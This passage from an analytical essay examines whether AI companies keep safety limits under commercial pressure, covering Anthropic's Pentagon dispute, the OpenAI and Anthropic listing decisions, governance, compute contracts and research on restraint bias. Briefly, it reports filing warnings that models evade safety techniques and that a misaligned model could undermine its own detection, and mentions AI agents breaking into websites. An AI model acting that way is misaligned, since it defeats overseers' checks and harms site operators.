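Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its terms left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans, according to Axios. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such objections. Although Anthropic could keep Claude out of these uses, the Pentagon could still turn to a rival.

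The two sides kept talking. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute. He also offered to supply the military at nominal cost while it moved to other models, but he kept both restrictions.

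### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official responded that Anthropic was still designated a risk.

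On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

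The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic. It had moved 90% of that work by 10 September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), and expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

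### What the refusal cost and what it earned

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic had raised 300 times that amount two weeks before the refusal. The threatened ban was far more serious. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute.

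A company asking a court for protection has reason to give a high estimate of its losses. In March the court suspended the measures challenged there. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the other designation and wrote of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). According to MeriTalk, after these two rulings Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

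Refusing also helped Anthropic. Axios reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Downloads are not revenue, but roughly 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace $100 million a year, and more than 8 million would replace $2 billion. A popular app could plausibly make up for the lost agreement, but probably not for the ban that Hegseth had threatened. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal impressed people Anthropic might want to hire.

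Amodei may have expected some of this goodwill, but he could hardly have counted on it to outweigh a government-wide ban. He knew about the threat when he refused, a day before the deadline. His refusal is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that its leaders can keep a limit under pressure.

The Pentagon case is imperfect evidence of restraint. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, which was a lapse, although it had never presented them as essential. The Pentagon's negotiator also says that Anthropic offered in December to consider exceptions to the remaining two if officials called to ask. The California court concluded that the government was punishing the company's public criticism more than its position on the contract. If so, Anthropic might have lost little more than the agreement by refusing quietly. But the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's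 security concerns, so the courts have not settled how much of the penalty resulted from keeping the two restrictions.

Under the hypothesis, outside capital is a source of pressure, since investors may push a company to grow. Here it may have helped Anthropic hold back by making the company less dependent on any one buyer. A company with $30 billion in new funding can afford to lose a customer worth $100 million a year.

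### Did these limits hold because they were narrow?

Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the same day that Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its broad promise to pause. Within two days, the company refused to give up two narrower limits.

| Limit | What keeping it required | Cost Anthropic could foresee | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in 2022 | Not releasing one chatbot | Lost income and fame, of unknown size | A little over half a year |
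| Mythos | Not selling one model generally | Lost sales and up to $100 million in credits | Nine weeks, until a safeguarded successor |
| Two military uses | Not accepting one contract term | An agreement worth up to $200 million and a wide ban | Still in force |
| Pledge to pause | Stopping work on stronger models until safeguards were ready | Possibly years of falling behind | Two years and five months, without forcing a long pause |

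A narrow limit leaves less room for convenient interpretation. Anthropic did not have to decide whether an ambiguous test had crossed a threshold before refusing Hegseth's terms, and everyone could see whether it had accepted them or kept its restrictions. But the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see or block what the military asked Claude to do, so it could not verify that the Pentagon obeyed them.

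Precise wording makes a lapse easier to notice, which may discourage some companies, but it does not stop all of them. xAI broke its numerical limit on lying in six days, and OpenAI apparently never delivered the exact share of computing power it had promised to safety research. Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons, which covered almost the same subject as one of Anthropic's two restrictions.

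Of Anthropic's three cases, only the military restrictions were existing limits that came under new pressure. The company decided to hold back Claude and Mythos when the models were already finished, so it was acting on what it wanted at the time. The pledge to pause, by contrast, was meant to bind the company later, when it might want something else. Anthropic may also have considered holding back other models but released them, and the public would be much less likely to hear about those decisions.

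How much a company stood to lose explains the pattern better than the form of its commitment. None of the three decisions required Anthropic to expect to fall years behind its rivals, whereas Karnofsky thought the pledge to pause might. The ASL-3 safeguards support this explanation, because they belonged to the same broad policy as the pledge but were manageable, and Anthropic kept them when it removed the pledge. Potential losses cannot be the whole explanation, though. xAI could have respected its own rule by delaying a coding model, with fairly little to lose, and did not, while Anthropic risked a great deal to limit two uses of Claude. Anthropic's leaders seem to have cared about those limits, which Amodei had defended in public and the company regarded as part of its purpose.

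The Pentagon case therefore counts against the claim that AI executives always overestimate their restraint. It doesn't rule out a general tendency to do so, since about half of the people in the snack study also did what they had said they would. Recovering smokers' recent conduct predicted their success better than their own forecasts did. Judged by its recent conduct, Anthropic has earned some trust to keep limits that lose it a customer, but much less to keep those that would make it fall behind the leading AI developers.

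The restriction on autonomous weapons may yet face a different kind of pressure, because Amodei defended it partly by arguing that today's models are too unreliable. That argument will weaken as models improve. If Anthropic then changes its terms, it will matter whether it had said beforehand how reliable a model would need to be.

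## Going public and asking for joint limits: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public that year. Six weeks later Anthropic filed to do so, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. An initial public offering (IPO) raises a lot of money but also adds pressure that a company cannot easily escape afterwards. The two decisions are worth comparing because the companies are similar and faced the same choice at about the same time.

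### What a listing adds

Both companies already had investors to satisfy, but a private company has a limited number of them and can explain a delay in confidence. A listed company publishes its results every quarter, and analysts compare those results with their own forecasts. If a safety test delays a release from late September to October, some revenue moves into the next quarter and the company may miss its target, even if it loses hardly any sales.

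Once a company is public, investors judge it daily through its share price. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, although US share indexes were at seven-month lows. The investment bank Needham set a target of $150, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An investor who pays $97 because she expects $150 is counting on rapid growth and would be disappointed if the company only held its position. The share price can also fall within hours because of a delay, but it never reflects an accident that the delay prevented.

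Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that misled them. This gives a listed company a reason to disclose dangers it might otherwise not mention, but also a reason to make vague promises, which are hard to prove false. Directors of an ordinary corporation also risk a lawsuit if they turn down money for the public's sake. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to turn down money for the public's sake.

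A listing also changes what employees have at stake. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reports, but the value of the rest still depends on the share price. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a pending share sale gave many employees a financial reason to want him back. At a listed company, employees with shares can check the share price to see how postponing a model has affected their savings. But being able to sell may also make it easier for employees to object or resign, because they have already made their money.

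### OpenAI waits

Sam Altman said on 11 September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that society needs time to deal with models at each level of capability, and that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders. He also said the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability.

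This looks like the behaviour of people with good self-control, who avoid temptation instead of trusting themselves to resist it. Altman seems to have expected public shareholders to make some safety decisions harder, and he delayed listing OpenAI. He also gave his reason before OpenAI faced that pressure, so people can hold him to it when the company lists.

But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since at least June, when the New York Times reported that a main consideration was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. Markets were unsettled in June and still were in September, when the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices. Altman's safety argument may have strengthened a decision the company had largely made for other reasons.

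OpenAI also had enough money to wait, having raised $122 billion privately in March. Safety can itself be a commercial reason to delay going public. In the weeks before the interview, groups of AI agents had broken into websites such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company that lists at such a time has to describe the danger to investors, who may then pay less for its shares, and it risks a lawsuit if it leaves something out.

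Altman said that OpenAI did not feel pressure to list, so the delay shows less restraint than it might seem to. He also ruled out a listing only in 2026, leaving later years open. In the following weeks OpenAI extended its advertising to 26 more countries, so it was not avoiding all commercial pressure. The delay is modest evidence that OpenAI's leaders recognise how shareholders can affect safety decisions. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had badly needed the money, or if Altman had named the safety conditions under which it would list. If the company goes public in 2027 because markets have recovered, with its safety problems much as they were, it will seem more likely that it delayed for financial reasons.

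### Anthropic goes ahead

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, which gave it "the option to go public". Three days later its research institute published a paper recommending that the world preserve the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had made a real sacrifice that spring for one of its safety positions. Its concern is whether Anthropic can keep making such sacrifices as a public company.

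Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which their models gain new abilities, Ma reports, and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October.

By the time the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), a record. The company received roughly $91.6 billion of that before fees. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a total of $81.3 billion, which would also be a record but leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

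Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand when it filed. Ample private capital may explain why OpenAI could wait, but Anthropic had it too, so it does not explain why the two companies chose differently. Anthropic's plans for computing power explain more, because they require far more money than it had.

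### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate money from votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
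| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The seven founders jointly hold a special share, and each also holds about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures suggest that together they own roughly a tenth of the company and control more than half of the general votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

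This arrangement protects the founders from one source of commercial pressure, their shareholders. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not vote Amodei out. But the arrangement does not guard against the founders' own judgement. At the offering price each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the shares would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which reduces what they personally stand to gain. The pledge may also make it easier for a founder to justify pursuing a high share price, because she intends to give most of the money away.

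The Trust is supposed to provide the judgement of people without such a stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five financially disinterested members. Four seats are now filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

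According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust generally elects and removes most of the directors but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. Its influence over a particular release is therefore mostly indirect. It would have to choose directors willing to overrule the chief executive, and those directors would have to prevail. OpenAI's directors had the same legal power to overrule their chief executive in 2023 but did not prevail.

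The Trust's authority also depends on who can change its terms. Its legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe for stockholders, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people who gain most from a higher share price can override the only body designed to have no financial stake in it. They may never want to, and many employees joined because of the company's mission, but they are most likely to disagree with the trustees when a limit threatens the value of their shares.

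Outside shareholders can do little to defend the Trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that they can enforce its terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. Even if only half of Anthropic's shares counted towards that total, a tenth of them would have cost about $70 billion at the offering price. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the Trust agreement.

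### What Anthropic told investors about safety

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but sets no rule for how much or when. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

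The filing warns investors that this might happen. Anthropic says it decides releases case by case and that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. It also warns that its stance can lose it business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

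Some of Anthropic's warnings concern its ability to control its models. Nolan reports that the company says its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic says this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It adds that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

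These passages suggest that the company thinks things could go wrong, but a prospectus is poor evidence of what a company privately believes. Unlike a press release, it lists every danger the company can think of, whether or not anyone there worries about it, to protect the company from lawsuits. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are risk factors. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound more like a normal company.

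He also found that Anthropic's business plan conflicts with Amodei's call to slow down. The company intends to use its models to build better ones, and says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. The same ability is a danger threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that on 2 November, eight days before declaring that threshold met, the company added a warning that it might do so "imminently". Investors were buying shares in a company that had described the same development as necessary for its business and as a reason for extra precautions.

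### How much Anthropic owes for computing power

Press reports on the October filing gave widely different figures for Anthropic's commitments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported planned spending of up to $567 billion. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in purchases from cloud providers, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

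Most of these figures can be reconciled, because leases (for the use of particular equipment or buildings) and cloud purchases (for computing as a service) are separate kinds of contract. The October filing left the combined total blank, so reporters had to add up the parts. The $417 billion in leases and the $475 billion in cloud purchases come to $892 billion, very close to the $895.4 billion total that, according to Rijo, Anthropic gave on 2 November.

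The lower total of about $800 billion probably uses an earlier count of leases. By 30 June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Those leases and the cloud purchases add up to $796 billion. Forlini's $567 billion matches neither sum and presumably leaves out some of the contracts.

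A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. The payments are spread very unevenly.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
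| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

(The second and third rows are calculated from the EconoTimes figures, assuming that the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments.)

Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver capacity, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic pays later. But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses what they provide, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

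### Why fixed payments create pressure regardless of belief

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each have revenue of 100, spend 70 on computing and 20 on everything else, and so make a profit of 10. Each then delays a model for safety reasons and loses a fifth of its revenue. The first pays for computing as it uses it, and its computing bill also falls by a fifth, to 56, so its profit drops by 6, to 4. The second has committed to paying 70 however much it uses, so its profit drops by 20, leaving it with a loss of 10.

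The calculation doesn't include managers' beliefs, so a company owes the same amount whether its chief executive is certain of her restraint or doubts it. Her confidence could matter earlier, when she decides whether to sign, because someone who expects to resist the pressure has less reason to fear it. Once she has signed, the company still owes the payments, even if her successor is realistic about how hard the pressure is to resist.

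Anthropic is in the second company's position. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, the $70.7 billion due over the next year would exceed it, leaving nothing for salaries. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 1/83 of what it now owes. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic tells investors it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

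Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, fewer than two more quarters of growth would cover the heavier payments due from late 2027, but the company expects growth to slow.

Sharma proposes that a board ask what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. Anthropic could easily afford one on cash alone, since 90 days of commitments come to about $17 billion at the first year's rate, against some $220 billion in the bank after the offering. In a longer pause with no revenue, the commitments alone would use up that cash in a little over two years. Anthropic could still earn some revenue by selling its existing models, but rivals with newer ones would gradually take its customers. The contracts make a pause of several years much harder than the kind of restraint the company has already shown, which lasted weeks or months.

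If Anthropic paused alone, it would also help its competitors. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, and both would keep collecting payments from Anthropic while training their own models.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to sign long contracts, apart from any confidence in its restraint. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. This was one of the main reasons a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss. In the earlier illustration, the savings from a long contract are part of b, the benefit of exposure.

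In December 2025 Amodei explained that contracting for too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while contracting for too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company planned for weak growth, with only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. This caution about demand may leave a cushion that could also pay for a safety delay. But the same money cannot cover both poor sales and a delay, and a dangerous new capability could easily appear in a year when sales are poor. The restraint-bias hypothesis would need evidence that Amodei discounted the contracts' effect on the company's limits because he trusted himself to keep those limits. In public he has discussed whether Anthropic could pay its bills, but not whether the contracts might affect its judgement.

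### Asking for limits that bind everyone

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta jointly called for a slowdown, arguing that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. By September their chief executives were saying similar things. Altman suggested that the leading companies might be close to a pact, and Amodei presented his evaluators as part of a broader plan to slow the whole field. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will provide the evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of the plan only if the industry does too.

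US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay the same for less. A pact to delay better models might therefore look like a cartel even if it were good for the world. For this reason, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety together. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

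On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case may be weak, because courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, not just of similar statements. But it shows that a company risks a lawsuit by announcing that it would slow down if its rivals did, which is how a pact to slow down would have to begin.

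In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the idea in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might reassure companies that the government would not take action against them, but it would not necessarily stop private customers from suing. Lobbying together for a law carries less legal risk. Competitors are generally free to do this, and a law that limited every developer would not require an agreement among them. Companies that say they cannot slow down alone could therefore seek limits this way without a waiver.

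The government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

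The accord at least sets the same terms for Anthropic as for SpaceX, whose AI business had the weakest safety record of the five developers compared earlier. A shared deadline also makes it harder for any company to use its rivals' inaction as an excuse. But the companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, who will start work before the standards exist. The deadlines also cover only oversight, so a company could meet all of them and still release its next model as fast as it liked.

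### An admission of weakness, or an excuse

In the July letter, the staff argued that restraint by one company would achieve little while others pressed ahead. Even someone with perfect self-control could believe that, so the letter was not an admission of weakness, and it doesn't show the opposite of restraint bias, which is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to resist temptation. Altman's remarks about the listing are closer to such an admission, because they imply that public shareholders could affect OpenAI's own decisions.

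Someone who doubts her willpower has a reason to avoid temptation, but someone who thinks restraint is useless on its own does not, and may even take on more exposure to keep up. Anthropic asked for a joint slowdown in September and listed in November, and its computing commitments grew by $5.5 billion between the two November amendments. That is consistent with a belief that restraint is useless on its own, but it also makes a joint slowdown harder. An agreement among all the leading developers would stop rivals from taking Anthropic's customers during a pause, but it would not cancel the payments, so every company that signs such contracts has more to lose from the limits it says it wants.

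The argument that no company can slow down alone can probably be sincere and still serve as an excuse, since self-serving bias affects sincere people. It is convenient for any company that would rather not slow down, and it contains enough truth to survive scrutiny. The steps a company takes without waiting for its rivals are therefore better evidence of its willingness to slow down than how often it calls for cooperation.

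On that measure Anthropic's record is mixed. It offered the evaluators access without asking others to do the same. Its six-week training delay and its pause on general releases came within days of its shares starting to trade, so a listing evidently does not rule out every delay. Both steps also weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. The cost is hard to estimate. Six weeks of computing commitments come to about $8 billion, but Anthropic can use the same machines to serve customers, so it probably lost much less.

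A company that meant its offer to slow down could say exactly what rivals would have to do, how their compliance would be checked, and what it would then give up. Antitrust law makes it risky to negotiate such terms with competitors, but less risky to propose them to a legislature. Neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have published terms that precise.

Anthropic has one internal check on using rivals to justify its own risks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But Sharma notes that if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. This gives the trustees a direct say over a decision, in addition to their power to choose directors. If Anthropic published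 how often it had asked for that approval and how often the trustees had refused, outsiders could begin to tell how much it relied on the argument about rivals.

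## Where a company's decision differs from a person's impulse

Some differences between an AI developer and an ex-smoker make restraint bias less likely in companies, and some make it more likely. Others would lead a company to take on commercial pressure and then give in to it even if its leaders knew exactly how much they could resist. Research on organisations helps to tell these apart, although none of the studies below measured people's confidence in their own restraint and then counted the temptations they accepted.

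### Months of meetings instead of a craving

A smoker can light a cigarette within seconds of wanting one, but a company's decision can take longer than any craving lasts. OpenAI removed its profit cap ten months after saying publicly that investors wanted ordinary shares, and Holden Karnofsky argued for a year before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. If restraint bias comes from failing to imagine a bodily urge, it should be weaker in decisions like these, because people have time to calm down and hear objections.

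But temptation can influence a decision without an urge. Beaudoin, Cianci and colleagues (2018), in *Bolstering Managers’ Resistance to Temptation via the Firm’s Commitment*, asked 112 experienced managers to imagine running a factory whose parent company was about to go public. Consultants had begun projects worth $3 million but had not billed for them, and each manager decided how much of that cost to record in the current year. The company wanted low costs to make its shares attractive. Some managers could make next year's bonus easier to earn by recording more now, and the finance chief did not know they had room to do so. These managers recorded $1.56 million on average, compared with $0.70 million for managers with a guaranteed bonus and no private information.

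The tempted managers recorded more than twice as much, even though the bonus was imaginary and nobody had to hurry. The projects were at an early stage, which left room for judgement, and the managers used it in their own favour. This looks like the self-serving bias of doctors who accept lunches. Taking longer to decide may even strengthen that bias by giving people more time to justify the choice that benefits them.

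Companies also have periods that come closer to a hot state. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and OpenAI declared its own in December 2025. During these periods, leaders move staff to urgent projects, shorten deadlines and concentrate on a rival. Someone who wrote a safety policy in a calmer year could easily underestimate how reasonable a shortcut will seem. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI during the board crisis of November 2023 also had only days to decide. But an emergency does not increase every kind of commercial pressure. OpenAI, for example, responded to its code red by postponing advertising. Restraint bias is therefore probably weaker in a company's ordinary decisions than in a person's, and closer to full strength in its emergencies.

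### Promises that someone else has to keep

An ex-smoker who says she will not relapse is predicting her own behaviour, but in a company the people who write a promise are often not the people who have to keep it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that their team would get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but they evidently did not control the chips. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time more than a year after it had published the policy he went on to rewrite.

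Restraint bias is a mistake about oneself, so strictly speaking it does not apply to a promise that binds a successor. Such a promise could be more realistic, because a founder who sees future executives as other people might doubt them more than she doubts herself. The medical residents surveyed in 2001 were far more likely to think themselves immune to drug company promotions than to think the same of other doctors. But people who work together tend to think of themselves as a group, so she may trust her future colleagues as much as she trusts herself.

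Lapses are more likely when one person makes a promise and another has to keep it. Whoever wrote an over-ambitious policy may have left by the time it becomes expensive, and so never learn that they promised too much. The executive who inherits the policy can drop it without feeling that they have broken their word. The theory of restraint bias fits best where the person who made the promise still runs the company, as is the case with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

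### The doubters leave

Unlike a person, who cannot discard the cautious side of their character, a company can lose its cautious employees. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 of a company's 100 employees doubt that it will keep its limits and the other 60 are confident that it will. Each year, 20% of the doubters and 5% of the confident employees resign, and the company replaces nobody. After three years, about 20 doubters and 51 confident employees remain, so the doubters' share has fallen from 40% to 28% although no one has changed their mind.

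A company is more prone to restraint bias than the individuals in it because its critics can leave. The people who remain have fewer colleagues to contradict them, so they become more confident. Jan Leike left OpenAI after his team struggled to get computing power, and Zoë Hitzig resigned on the day it began testing advertisements. Both then criticised the company in public, but they could no longer object in its meetings.

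Staff who still have doubts may not voice them, even when they are acting in good faith. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that employees of AI companies have reasons to avoid confronting their employer, including their salary, their shares and the hope of influencing the technology from inside.

Selection can also work in the other direction, since a reputation for caution attracts cautious recruits, as it did at Anthropic. But its founders had left OpenAI, and by starting their own company they added another competitor to the race.

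### Money that pays for the mission

Revenue can pay for safety research and the computing power it needs, whereas a cigarette does nothing to help a smoker quit. A company that accepts commercial pressure may therefore be making a sensible trade, which makes it harder to infer restraint bias from the company's exposure to that pressure. The potential benefit to safety also makes a lapse easier to excuse, because executives can describe almost any profitable decision as support for the mission.

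*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) studied how overconfident chief executives invest their companies' money, using data on 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. It classed chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held on to stock options when the shares had risen far above the price at which the options let them buy. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious one would cash in some of these options when she could. Inside knowledge does not seem to explain why the overconfident executives waited, because on average they did no better than if they had sold and bought an index fund.

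The overconfident executives invested about 23 cents more than the others for each extra dollar of cash flow. Malmendier and Tate suggest that such executives overrate their own projects and think the market undervalues their shares. Because they do not want to sell shares, they spend freely when the company has cash and cut back when it does not. They were also more likely to borrow than to issue shares when they needed outside money.

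This result counts against the restraint-bias hypothesis about who accepts investors' money. An executive with this kind of overconfidence should be reluctant to sell shares, but Anthropic raised about $187 billion from investors in 2026. Either its leaders were not overconfident in this sense, or investors were so optimistic that its leaders did not see the shares as underpriced. The theory fits Anthropic's computing contracts better, because fixed payments resemble debt and leave all the expected gains to existing shareholders. However, the study concerns confidence in a project's returns, and a chief executive can overrate her products while being realistic about how much investors will influence her.

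Press coverage may offer a way to measure AI executives' confidence without asking them. Option records are of little use while a company is private, but *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) also compared chief executives' investment decisions with how the press portrayed them.

Malmendier and Tate add that paying executives in shares is unlikely to correct the problem, because overconfident executives already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests. Similarly, a leader who overestimates her restraint already cares about keeping the limit, so giving her more reason to care would not correct her overestimate.

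### Moral credit

A mission may also lead to lapses through moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do something less good afterwards. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) looked for this pattern in 49 Fortune 500 companies whose chief executives had received substantial press coverage. According to Morgeson, Aguinis and colleagues (2013), in *Extending Corporate Social Responsibility Research to the Human Resource Management*, Ormiston and Wong took ratings of each company's conduct from a firm that advises ethical investors, and had judges rate how strongly each chief executive presented himself or herself as moral.

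Companies that had acted more responsibly in the past later did more irresponsible things, especially if the chief executive cultivated a moral image. Sean Nealon, in the University of California's account of the research, puts the rate at about one harmful action for every five good ones.

The sample is small, and companies that do more of everything may do more good and more harm. Famous examples are not conclusive either. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review, discusses Volkswagen, which publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its misconduct came to light, and Enron, whose chief executive was a leading philanthropist. Researchers remember these companies because of their scandals, and many companies with similar records of good works never had one.

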